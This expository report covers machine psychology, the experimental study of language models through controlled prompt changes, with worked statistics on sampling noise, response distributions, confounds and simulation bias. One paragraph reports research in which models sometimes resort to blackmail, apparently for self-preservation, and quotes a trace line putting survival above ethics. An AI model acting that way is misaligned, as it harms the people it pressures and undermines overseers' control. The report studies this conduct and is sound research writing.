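# Machine psychology: testing language models with controlled changes of input and measuring how their answers shift

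## What it means to use a language model as an experimental participant

Machine psychology is the study of language models using experimental methods that psychologists developed for people. A researcher collects many answers to a question from a model, changes one thing about the question or the settings, collects many more answers, and measures how they differ from the first set. The approach took shape between 2019 and 2024. Much of its appeal is that it requires no access to a model's internals, which several leading companies keep private.

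### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their illustration "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the draw gives "all", the next distribution puts 0.77 on "the". The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer answers work the same way, with one factor for each token:

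P(w1, w2, w3 | prompt) = P(w1 | prompt) × P(w2 | prompt, w1) × P(w3 | prompt, w1, w2)

The vertical bar reads "given", and the prompt is the text that the user supplies. A change anywhere in the prompt can alter every factor in the product. An unusual early draw can also alter the later factors, because each generated token becomes part of the input for the next. A setting called temperature controls how concentrated the draws are on the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token each time.

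Developers usually precede the user's text with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. It can be one sentence asking for concise and correct answers, but the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Anyone who runs an experiment in a consumer chat product is therefore testing the model together with instructions that somebody else wrote.

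Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. Developers encourage this with a late stage of training on multi-step problems whose solutions can be checked. The model samples the trace token by token, as it does any other text, so the same prompt can produce different traces, which can lead to different answers. The probability of an answer is therefore its average probability across all possible traces, weighted by how likely each trace is.

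### Conditions, manipulations and shifts

Duan, Li and Cai (2024) give a simple example in *MacBehaviour*, a software package for running experiments on language models. The example adapts a 1999 study of English speakers by Cassidy and colleagues. The model is told to repeat and complete a sentence fragment, either "Although Pelcra was sick" or "Although Pelcrad was sick". The experiment tests whether the continuation calls this person "he" or "she", because English speakers tend to treat a made-up name as feminine when it ends in a vowel sound, as in Pelcra, and as masculine when it ends in a consonant, as in Pelcrad.

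A condition is one version of the input together with the settings. The manipulation is the deliberate difference between two conditions, here a single consonant. A completion is one generated answer. The response distribution gives the probability of each answer the model can give to a fixed prompt under fixed settings. Researchers cannot observe this distribution directly in most commercial models, so they estimate it by collecting many completions and sorting them into categories such as "feminine pronoun", "masculine pronoun" and "neither".

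The shift is the difference between the response distributions of two conditions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a feminine pronoun appears in 80 of 100 completions for Pelcra and 50 of 100 for Pelcrad. The estimated shift is 30 percentage points. Researchers often express the shift as a difference in log-odds. The odds of a feminine pronoun are 4 to 1 in the first condition and 1 to 1 in the second, so the difference is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. A difference of zero would mean that the final consonant had no effect.

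Duan and colleagues ran the comparison on GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B and Vicuna-1.5 13B and found the human pattern in all three. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the study's design is now more useful than its result.

### Where the method came from

The idea of studying machines this way is older than chatbots. In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) proposed a science that would study algorithms roughly as ethologists study animals. They adopted the four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual develops it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. Their machines were mostly trading programs, pricing algorithms and driverless cars. They objected that the people who study such systems are mostly the people who build them, who are trained to raise scores on standard tasks but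 seldom to design experiments on behaviour. They also pointed out that the public can often observe only a commercial system's inputs and outputs. One design they described compares a single machine with itself across different conditions, and this became the basic design of machine psychology.

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, applied the idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of their tasks came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people choose between gambles. Kahneman and Tversky had designed pairs of problems so that a particular bias would make the answers differ. In the pair for the framing effect, the two problems are formally equivalent, but one describes the options as gains and the other as losses. Binz and Schulz set the temperature to 1, obtained the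 probability that GPT-3 would pick a given option in each problem, and computed the log-odds ratio between the two, the same quantity as the 1.39 above. They also counterbalanced the order of the options so that a preference for whichever came first would cancel out.

GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases tested. It showed a framing effect and a certainty effect, which is the tendency to favour a guaranteed outcome over a risky one of slightly higher expected value. It also gave more weight to a difference between two small probabilities, such as 1 and 2 per cent, than to the same difference between two larger ones.

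The same paper also shows how an experiment differs from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring performance, because Binz and Schulz used gambles for both. For the benchmark, they gave GPT-3 more than 13,000 gambles and computed its regret, the gap between the expected value of the best option and that of the option chosen. The largest of the four GPT-3 models did better than chance and somewhat worse than people. The paired problems instead test what the model's choices depend on, so neither answer needs to be right or wrong. A model could have very low regret and still show a marked framing effect if the wording changes its choices only where both gambles are worth nearly the same, because choosing the worse one there adds almost no regret.

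Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 on twelve well-known vignettes. It got six right and made the mistakes that people make on the other six, but its performance looked less impressive when they altered the texts. In Wason's card selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant has to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. GPT-3 gave the accepted answer, A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it answered A and K. They suspected that GPT-3's training text had included these problems or similar ones, so they used a program to generate the problems for their other tasks.

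GPT-3's particular biases have not lasted, but language models' sensitivity to how a question is presented has proved more durable. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three items of a test of hasty reasoning, for example, but before the end of 2023 Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski had published a paper whose title said that human-like biases of this sort had disappeared in ChatGPT. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) still lists the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format among the things that simulated behaviour depends on.

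Studies like Binz and Schulz's had begun to appear in 2022 without a common name or common rules, and Hagendorff (2023) supplied both in *Machine Psychology*. He defined the field as treating language models as participants in psychology experiments and studying the correlation between prompts and completions rather than the network's architecture. His rules include rewording any task borrowed from the literature and testing many versions of it. He also warned that, because an experiment can take only a few minutes to run, researchers may be tempted to keep adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want, and he asked them to at least publish their code and data. A larger team, with members from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and TU Munich, rewrote the paper in 2024, according to IRIS3D's *New Publication* (2024), a notice from Hagendorff's research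 group in Stuttgart.

Some of the 2023 advice fits poorly with the rest. Hagendorff recommended using the largest available model and listed additions to the prompt that improve reasoning, such as "Let's think step by step". This is sensible when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. But in a study of how wording changes a model's answers, an instruction to think step by step is another manipulation and should be tested in a separate condition. Hagendorff did acknowledge that such additions could themselves be studied.

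Interpretability research looks inside the same models for the structures that carry out a computation, such as the components that link a verb to its object, an example Jurafsky and Martin describe. This work requires the model's weights, the trained numbers in the network, which the owners of closed models do not release. An experiment requires only prompts and completions, but it explains less, because different mechanisms can produce the same shift in answers. GPT-3's framing effect might have come from the way the network represented gains and losses, or from imitating the many texts in which people choose this way or psychologists describe them doing so. The choice probabilities alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

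### Learning about the model, and using it to stand in for people

Researchers can use identical completions as evidence for very different claims. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (Ong, 2024) illustrates this with a cartoon in which a model faces a choice and outputs a star. One researcher concludes that the model "can star-ify", while another concludes that people may star-ify under certain conditions. The claim about people requires much stronger evidence.

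Using language models in place of human participants is called silicon sampling. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which gives a description of the person or group to imitate (for example, American women over 40), then a stimulus such as a short story, then the questionnaire. Early results were encouraging. Argyle and colleagues gave models sociodemographic backstories and reproduced the response distributions of human subgroups, as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) recounts. Aher and colleagues reproduced classic experiments but also found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which models answered more accurately than people do. Hagendorff called studies of this kind "reverse machine psychology".

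Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each human observation from a survey experiment on accuracy judgements into a prompt, had models answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistical analyses on the human and model answers. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes of the effects and how they depended on other variables differed from model to model.

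Whether a mismatch between a model's answers and people's counts as a failure depends on the study's aim. Suppose that changing how a question is framed shifts people's answers by 20 percentage points and a model's by 5. If the researcher wants to predict people's answers, the model is off by 15 points. If the researcher wants to understand the model, the 5-point shift is the finding, and the human figure is an interesting but optional comparison. A model with no framing effect would be useless for predicting the effect in people, but a researcher studying the model might welcome the result. Liu and colleagues say that claims about people require evidence that the model's answers correspond to theirs, whereas in a study of AI behaviour both agreement with human findings and departure from them are informative.

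In this report, machine psychology means studying the language model itself. Researchers also use models as stand-ins for groups of people, and the two aims are easy to confuse because they share many methods, including prompts that assign a persona, a character or role for the model to adopt. Researchers studying the model measure how the persona changes its answers, while those using it as a stand-in check whether its answers match the real group's.

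### An unusual participant

Human participants remember the previous question, get tired, and form theories about what the experimenter wants. A researcher can remove the influence of earlier trials on a model by opening a new conversation. Duan and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, every trial gets a new conversation. In the other, all trials share one conversation, so each new prompt includes the earlier questions and answers. The second design suits a close replication of a human study, or a study of how earlier trials affect later ones. Liu and colleagues' software can also ask the model a question in the middle of an experiment and then leave both the question and the answer out of later prompts. The answer still reflects everything that came before, but the question doesn't affect the rest of the experiment. This isn't possible with human participants, who may remember the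 question.

Resetting the model also removes an old dilemma of experimental design. If a psychologist puts different people in each condition, the groups may have differed to begin with, but if the same people go through every condition, the earlier ones may affect their later answers. The same model can go through all the conditions, each in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others.

A language model can also answer the same question thousands of times. Ong considers the variation among those answers desirable, because people's answers vary too and psychologists have long dealt with this by collecting samples and analyzing them statistically. He objects to studies that set the temperature to 0 for reproducibility, and cites Binz and Schulz as an example. His criticism is fair for most of their paper, but the test for gambling biases, described above, used temperature 1.

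It is harder to say what the thousands of answers are a sample of. Binz and Schulz asked whether a language model should count as one participant or many, since it is one system trained to mimic text by many writers, and they left the question open. They described 3,200 runs of one task as amounting to data from ten participants. Duan and colleagues compare a fresh conversation to a person who comes in to do just one trial. For a claim about the model, it is safer to treat repeated completions as draws from one response distribution. Collecting more completions gives a more precise estimate of that distribution, but no information about how the model would respond to a different wording.

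Prior exposure to a test is harder to rule out with a language model than with a human volunteer. A psychologist can turn away someone who has studied the Wason task, but a model's training text may contain the task, the accepted answer and decades of commentary on why people get it wrong. Outsiders cannot check this for many commercial models because the companies do not publish what they trained on.

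## Why a single answer is not enough evidence

A single completion shows that a model can give a certain answer under certain conditions, but not how often it does. One completion from each condition is therefore poor evidence of a shift.

### One answer from each condition

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model answers yes 60 per cent of the time in the baseline condition and 75 per cent of the time in the treatment condition, where the researcher has applied the manipulation. The true shift is 15 percentage points. A researcher who doesn't know this asks the question once in each condition, with four possible results:

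| Baseline answer | Treatment answer | Probability | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 | None |
| No | No | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 | None |
| No | Yes | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 | More yes answers |
| Yes | No | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 | Fewer yes answers |

The two answers match 55 per cent of the time, so the researcher will most likely see no effect. They are in the right order 30 per cent of the time and in the wrong order 15 per cent, so a third of the comparisons that show a difference show it in the wrong direction.

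A difference between the two answers is not evidence of a shift either. If the manipulation did nothing and the model answered yes 60 per cent of the time in both conditions, the answers would differ 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48 per cent of the time. That is slightly more often than the 45 per cent expected if the manipulation raised the rate of yes answers from 60 to 75 per cent. Even the most favourable result, a no followed by a yes, has a probability of 0.30 with the effect and 0.24 without it. A researcher who initially thought the effect as likely as not should be only 56 per cent confident in it after seeing that result.

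Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) state the argument formally in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They write S(x) for the distribution of answers to an input x, and x′ for the changed input. Asking once with each input gives one draw from S(x) and one from S(x′), and these can differ by chance even if the distributions are identical. Testing the hypothesis that S(x) = S(x′) therefore takes many draws from each. Because many answers are whole paragraphs, Rauba and colleagues measure how similar the answers to x are to one another, which shows how much answers vary when the input stays the same, and then how similar they are to the answers to x′.

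A real model's answers can be as evenly split as those in the invented example. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and ran each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts with variable answers, the model answered yes 46.3 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt disagree about half the time. The prompts varied the candidate's name to suggest a man or a woman, Black or White, so anyone who ran each version once could easily have mistaken chance for discrimination or missed real discrimination. The figure isn't typical, since Macar and colleagues picked the model and the prompts for their variability.

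A reasoning trace is also just one sample of many the model could have produced. Macar and colleagues also studied a scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Some traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers regenerated the traces many times from the point where such a sentence appeared. When its content did not reappear later in the trace, the mix of outcomes was almost the same, although a reader of a single trace would naturally take survival for the motive.

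Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that identical runs on programming tasks produced different scores even at that setting. The 2024 version of Hagendorff's paper still recommended temperature 0 for exact reproducibility.

### How sampling noise comes to look like an effect of the prompt

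Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the effects of repeated sampling, the prompt and the choice of model on responses. They gave 12 models ten prompts and collected 100 completions for each pairing, 12,000 in all. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle, a version of a standard psychological test of creativity. One prompt was a baseline. Five applied a prompting technique, such as supplying an example or assigning the persona of the most creative person on the planet. The other four made smaller changes: rephrasing the prompt, reordering its information, adding a formatting rule and introducing some typing errors. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores within each completion and counted the ideas.

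They then split the variation in the scores into parts with a statistical model:

Y_mpr = μ + α_m + β_p + (αβ)_mp + ε_mpr

Y_mpr is the score of run r when language model m receives prompt p, and μ is the overall average. The term α_m is the amount by which that model scores above or below average with all prompts, and β_p is the same for the prompt across all models. The interaction, (αβ)_mp, is the extra effect of a prompt on one particular model. Whatever changes when the same model receives the same prompt again goes into ε_mpr. The shares of the total variance were as follows:

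| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of prompt and model | 12.07% | about 10.8% (the remainder) |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Changing the prompt affected originality considerably, which several prompts were designed to increase. It had very little effect on the number of ideas, which none of the prompts mentioned. Differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for eight times as much of the variance in that number as differences between prompts.

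Suppose a researcher gives one model each of the ten prompts once. The scores will differ because of β_p, (αβ)_mp and ε_mpr, but with one score per prompt the researcher cannot separate the noise, ε_mpr, from the other two terms, and attributes the whole spread to the prompts. In Haase and colleagues' figures for the number of ideas, the real effects of the prompts on one model contribute 4.22 + 10.83 = 15.05 units of variance, and repeated sampling contributes 33.70. Noise would therefore make up 33.70 / 48.75, or 69 per cent, of the apparent effect of the prompts. For originality, it would make up 18 per cent. Averaging 100 completions per prompt reduces the noise variance a hundredfold, which lowers its share for the number of ideas to about 2 per cent.

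These are averages over very different models. GPT 5.1 listed 216 ideas on average with the baseline prompt and 192 with the rephrased one, but the standard deviations, which measure how far a single run typically falls from the average, were 132 and 125. The difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 182 ideas, while the averages differed by only 24. By contrast, the creative persona raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's originality from 3.50 to 4.26, with standard deviations of only 0.06 and 0.11. One completion from each condition would almost always have given the right order, but a researcher with only those two completions could not have known that the noise was so small.

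The share of noise for originality is also low partly because of the scoring. A completion contained 48 ideas on average, and averaging their scores removes much of the chance variation before the analysis starts. An experiment in which each completion yields one yes or no doesn't get this reduction. The shares in the table would change with other tasks, prompts and models, and Haase and colleagues used only one object, the plastic bottle.

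### Estimating a response distribution by repeated calls

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, set out a procedure for estimating a response distribution:

1. Define the task.
2. Select the model.
3. Fix the prompt, the sampling settings and any other relevant conditions.
4. Run the task N times through the model's API, the interface through which programs send it prompts. Start every run afresh, with no earlier context.
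5. Collect all the answers.
6. Calculate each answer's share of the total. If answer i appears n_i times, its estimated probability is n_i / N.

The researcher then changes the input and repeats the procedure.

In the sixth step, researchers must decide which completions count as the same answer. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's conditions, 50 completions contained 23 different texts, all of which named the same music album. Counting each text as a separate answer would make these unanimous completions look varied. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted the completions by hand and advise others to validate whatever method they use, because it affects every later number.

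The albums come from a case study in which they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever, with no explanation. They ran the question 50 times at each of three temperatures. In the baseline condition the answer was always either Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* or the Beatles' *Abbey Road*. In the other conditions, a remark preceded the same question. The table gives the share of answers naming *The Dark Side of the Moon*:

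| Remark before the question | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| The user is female | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The album is overrated | 74% | 58% | 50% |
| The user doesn't like the album | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Garcia-Lorite and Merino label the leading album "reinforced" or "weakened" when its share moves by more than 6 percentage points, or three answers in 50. They intend the labels only as description, and the threshold is too low to rule out chance. If the album's true share were 88 per cent, its count in two sets of 50 answers would differ by more than three over a quarter of the time. The increase of four to eight answers for female users is therefore suggestive at best, although it occurs at all three temperatures. Calling the album overrated reduced its count by 8, 15 and 16 answers out of 50, and chance is unlikely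 to explain the two larger falls.

The third step, fixing the conditions, applies to how the input is divided into prompts as well as to its wording. Garcia-Lorite and Merino normally sent the remark and the question as two separate prompts. When the remark said that the user was Nigerian, the model named several different albums at temperature 2.0, including one by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. When they put the remark and the question into a single prompt and ran it 300 times, every completion gave the same answer. A researcher who used separate prompts in one condition and a single prompt in the other would measure the effect of that change along with the intended one. All these results come from one small model, so they illustrate the procedure but provide little evidence about other models.

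### Questions that seem to have only one answer

Some questions always get the same answer, and repeating them seems unnecessary. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and morality, with 119 positions to choose from. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. For 53 of the positions, either every model chose the position every time or no model ever did.

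How much the other answers varied depended on the model. Two runs of Claude Opus 5 led to different choices on 5 per cent of the questions. Two runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 21 per cent, nearly as often as runs of two different models, which averaged 22 per cent.

Other studies have also found that the consistency of repeated answers varies by model and by question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models answered a survey item ten times on behalf of each of 340 respondents. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the runs and 0 means no more than chance, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and the other two scored 0.97. *CogGym* (2026) compares the spread of models' repeated answers with the spread among human participants. Claude Opus had 10 per cent of the human variability and GPT-5.2 had 72 per cent. In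 *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about healthcare, the most common answer accounted for between 63 and 84 per cent of a typical model's runs, depending on the question.

A researcher can't tell from the question, or from the first answer, whether the model would always answer that way. The only way to find out is to repeat the question, and even that only puts an upper limit on how often the model answers differently. If the model gives some other answer with probability p, the chance that it never does so in 20 completions is (1 − p)^20, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.14. Twenty identical answers are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a model that answers differently up to 14 per cent of the time. After ten identical answers, the number Lopez-Sola and colleagues collected from each model, the limit is 26 per cent, and after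 100 it is 3 per cent.

This matters most when the rare answer is the important one, as in tests of whether a model ever produces something harmful. If a model gives an answer 1 per cent of the time, three completions will miss it about 97 times out of 100. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested produced some failures under repeated sampling, and that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt underestimated the risk. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also missed answers with smaller samples. When they included the remark that the user doesn't like *The Dark Side of the Moon*, 50 runs at temperature 2.0 produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven. The baseline question still had only two answers after 300 runs, so the number of completions a study needs depends partly on the distribution it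 is trying to estimate.

### Shifts that leave the commonest answer unchanged

In an experiment, keeping only the most common answer from each condition can hide a difference between conditions, though it is reasonable for someone who needs one answer to act on. In the invented example, 60 per cent of completions are "yes" in one condition and 75 per cent in the other. The most common answer is "yes" in both, so the measured effect would be zero however many completions the researcher collected.

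In the album study, at temperature 2.0, the remark that *The Dark Side of the Moon* is overrated cut the album's share of answers from 82 to 50 per cent and increased the number of different albums named from two to five. It remained the most common answer at all three temperatures.

Researchers can see such movements in some systems without repeated sampling. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images by choosing from a fixed list, and that output a probability for every answer on the list. They changed how the question was presented or added text to it. When the chosen answer stayed the same, the probabilities still moved by 2.92 to 8.97 per cent on average. One run of a prompt on such a model gives the researcher the whole distribution, much as the option probabilities did when Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3. But if a model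 generates a reasoning trace first, one run gives only the probabilities that follow from that trace.

Keeping only the most common answer can also exaggerate a change. In a two-way choice, a drop from 51 to 49 per cent reverses the winner even though the answers have barely changed. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user was American, *Abbey Road* led by 64 per cent to 36 at temperature 0.8, *The Dark Side of the Moon* led by 52 to 46 at temperature 1.3, and *Abbey Road* led again by 58 to 42 at temperature 2.0. A list of winners would show the model's preference reversing twice as the temperature rose. But the lead at temperature 1.3 was 26 answers to 23, and another 50 runs could easily have put *Abbey Road* ahead.

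## Designing a controlled comparison, with one experiment followed from start to finish

A researcher can run an experiment correctly and still draw a conclusion it does not support. Researchers therefore start by deciding what they want to claim, because some claims need far more evidence than others.

### Four kinds of claim

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, sorts research with language models into four kinds, according to the part the model plays in the argument:

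| The model as | Typical claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The model sorts texts by sentiment reliably | Agreement with human coders or another trusted standard, on texts that the researcher did not use when writing the prompt |
| Object of evaluation | The model shows a stable pattern of behaviour | Similar results from repeated runs and reworded prompts; agreement with related measures but not with unrelated ones; controls against confounding if the claim is about a manipulation |
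| Simulator of people | The model's answers match those of a particular population | Data from that population, which the answers match in spread and correlations as well as in averages |
| Cognitive model | The model works through a problem as people do | Interventions inside the network, such as disabling a component, that change behaviour as the theory predicts |

Claims further down the table need stronger evidence, and Lin calls it a category error to support a claim with evidence that suits a weaker one. For example, a high score on stories about characters with false beliefs shows that the model answers such questions accurately, but not that it keeps track of what the characters believe, since it may have seen very similar stories in training.

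A language model that simulates people can give realistic answers and still get the effect of a treatment wrong. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) assessed the same simulated individuals on how realistic their answers were and how accurately they reproduced treatment effects, and found that the two diverged. A researcher who wants to predict an effect on people therefore has to check predicted effects against measured ones.

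Most experiments in machine psychology evaluate the model itself. Lin's worked example is a plan to study "LLM selfhood". The model reads a story that stresses either individualism or collectivism, then chooses among four ways of responding to an ambiguous request. If the answers shift, Lin would have the researcher claim only that the story changed the model's self-referential answers under the conditions tested, not that the model has a malleable self.

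### From the claim to the conditions

A good prediction names the direction, the outcome and the comparison, so that the data can contradict it. "The story will affect the answers" is too vague, because almost any change to a prompt moves the probabilities a little. Lin recommends registering the prompts, the model version, the settings, the analysis and a small number of main comparisons before collecting data. This guards against the endless prompt adjustment that Hagendorff warned about. Lin also wants researchers to disclose the wordings they tried and abandoned.

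The control should differ from the treatment in only one respect. Lin's companion review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), criticises a study that simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and American participants in English. Any difference could come from the assigned culture or from the language of the prompt. The study needed to run all four combinations of culture and language to separate the two effects. Differences in settings or date can cause the same problem. If a researcher collects all the control answers one week and all the treatment answers the next, and the provider updates the model in between, the update becomes part of the manipulation. Alternating the two conditions spreads such a change evenly over both.

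A prompt with a story is also longer than a prompt without one, a difference that is easier to overlook. Lin lists unequal length among the confounds of prompt experiments. A placebo, meaning a neutral text of about the same length in the same position, controls for it. In the selfhood example, this could be a story about the weather. The difference in answers between the individualist story and the weather story then estimates the effect of the content, while the difference between the weather story and no story estimates the effect of adding any text at all. If the two original stories lead to different answers, either story could have shifted them, and only a neutral condition shows which.

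Each trial should normally start in a fresh conversation, and the researcher should counterbalance both the labels of the options and their order. Two options can be labeled in two ways and listed in two orders, so the researcher runs all four versions equally often.

The model also has to interpret the manipulation as the researcher intends. A prompt such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" may make agreement more likely because agreement tends to follow such sentences in text. Lin doubts that this amounts to social pressure. A basic check is to show the model the same material in a separate conversation and ask about its content, for instance how many people agreed. Reasoning traces can reveal subtler misreadings. *UnexpectedParrots* includes a draft survey question about how often people had come across AI-made content. Simulated participants who knew little about AI reasoned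 that they would be bad at spotting such content and answered "rarely", so the question measured their confidence in spotting it as well as their exposure to it. Traces can also misdescribe how the model reached its answer, so Lin treats them as clues to follow up with changed prompts.

Finally, the researcher can cross the manipulation with variations that shouldn't matter, such as labelling the options with letters or digits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a story shifts the answers by 12 percentage points on average. If the shift is 13 points with letters and 11 with digits, the labels make little difference. If it is 24 points with letters and zero with digits, the average is still 12, but it would be wrong to attribute the shift to the story alone. Effects of option order and labels are common in language models.

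### When one changed fact changes the background

Even with all these precautions, one problem remains, which Gui and Toubia found in simulated shopping (*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, 2023). They took 40 supermarket products and varied each price in eleven steps, from zero to twice the normal price, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. At each price, they asked the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether a customer would buy the product.

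About 1,000 people who answered similar questions bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose with the price and then fell. To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the current price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's previous purchase and for competing products. Because the model infers whatever the prompt leaves out about the simulated customer, changing the price can also change that customer's past, which can't happen with a person in a survey.

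In real shops these things do go together, so the inference is reasonable. But the prompt can be read as asking either what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price at $8 or what a customer does in a shop where the price happens to be $8. In causal inference notation, the first question concerns P(purchase | do(price)) and the second P(purchase | price). However good the model is, a single prompt cannot get the right answer to both.

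Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, state the problem more generally (this is Victoria Lin of Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon; Zhicheng Lin wrote the workflow and the review). Let x stand for everything about the simulated person and situation that the prompt leaves open. A randomised experiment and a simulated one average over x differently:

Experiment: average answer = sum over x of (answer given the condition and x) × P(x)

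Simulation: average answer = sum over x of (answer given the condition and x) × P(x | condition)

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half of all shops are cheap and half are expensive. At $5, 60 per cent of customers buy the product in a cheap shop and 90 per cent in an expensive one, where the alternatives cost more. At $8, the figures are 20 and 60 per cent. When an experiment sets the price at random, purchases fall from 75 to 40 per cent, a drop of 35 points. Now suppose the model answers as if the shop were cheap nine times out of ten when the prompt gives a price of $5, and as if it were expensive nine times out of ten when the price is $8. Purchases then fall from 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 90 = 63 per cent to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56 per cent, a drop of 7 points, which is only a fifth of the drop in the experiment.

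How serious this problem is depends on the claim. It invalidates any prediction about shoppers. A researcher can still correctly say that raising the price in this prompt lowers the model's purchases by 7 points, but not that the model is almost indifferent to price, because the shop the model assumes also differs between the two conditions.

Stating the background in the prompt only partly corrects the problem. When Gui and Toubia added demographic details, the results improved but remained wrong. When they fixed the competing price in the Coca-Cola case, the simulated customers bought if Coca-Cola cost no more than its competitor and refused otherwise. Real customers are less attentive to such differences, and the stated price had become too prominent. In another test, Gui and Toubia raised the number of stated characteristics from 14 to 30 in steps, and the error fell at first but later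 rose.

Their preferred remedy is to explain the experiment's design to the model, including the range from which the price is randomly drawn. This reduced the error in all the GPT models they tested, up to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and just over 60 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's estimates of the purchase probability were off by an average of 53 percentage points with the original prompt, which is worse than guessing 50 per cent every time, and by 40 with the new one. Training the model on the human answers helped much more, reducing the error to 13 points without the explanation and 11 with it.

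The comparison also breaks the rule of changing only one thing. The original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customers and described the random prices. Either change could have produced the improvement.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) lists the model's unawareness of the experiment among the requirements for a valid simulation, and tests it by asking models to guess a study's aim from its instructions alone. Only 17.3 per cent of published simulations of strategic interaction and social dilemmas met this requirement. Lin also warns that describing the experiment explicitly may alter the behaviour under study. A researcher studying the model itself needs to include the description as a separate experimental condition.

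Lin and colleagues propose testing for this problem by asking about something that the manipulation could not have changed in a real person, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, and the model may start to play a serious athlete. After each conversation, the researcher can ask the simulated man about a stable trait, then compare the two sets of answers by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 60 per cent of the simulated men are athletes after one coach and 30 per cent after the other, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. With 50 completions per condition and a true share of one half in both, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.08.

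Lin and colleagues found such drift in several major families of models. To reduce it, they asked the simulated people about traits the prompt had left open, pooled the answers from the two conditions, drew one at random, and added it to the description of the person in both conditions. This worked well when the added traits were relevant to the treatment and the outcome. With less relevant traits, the benefit was inconsistent and the bias sometimes grew.

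### A game with a prediction that could fail

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, avoided much of this problem by choosing a task whose relevant facts fit in the prompt. He wanted to know whether language models can be unpredictable when it pays to be. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row can play Top or Bottom, and Column can play Left or Right. In one condition the prizes are:

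| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

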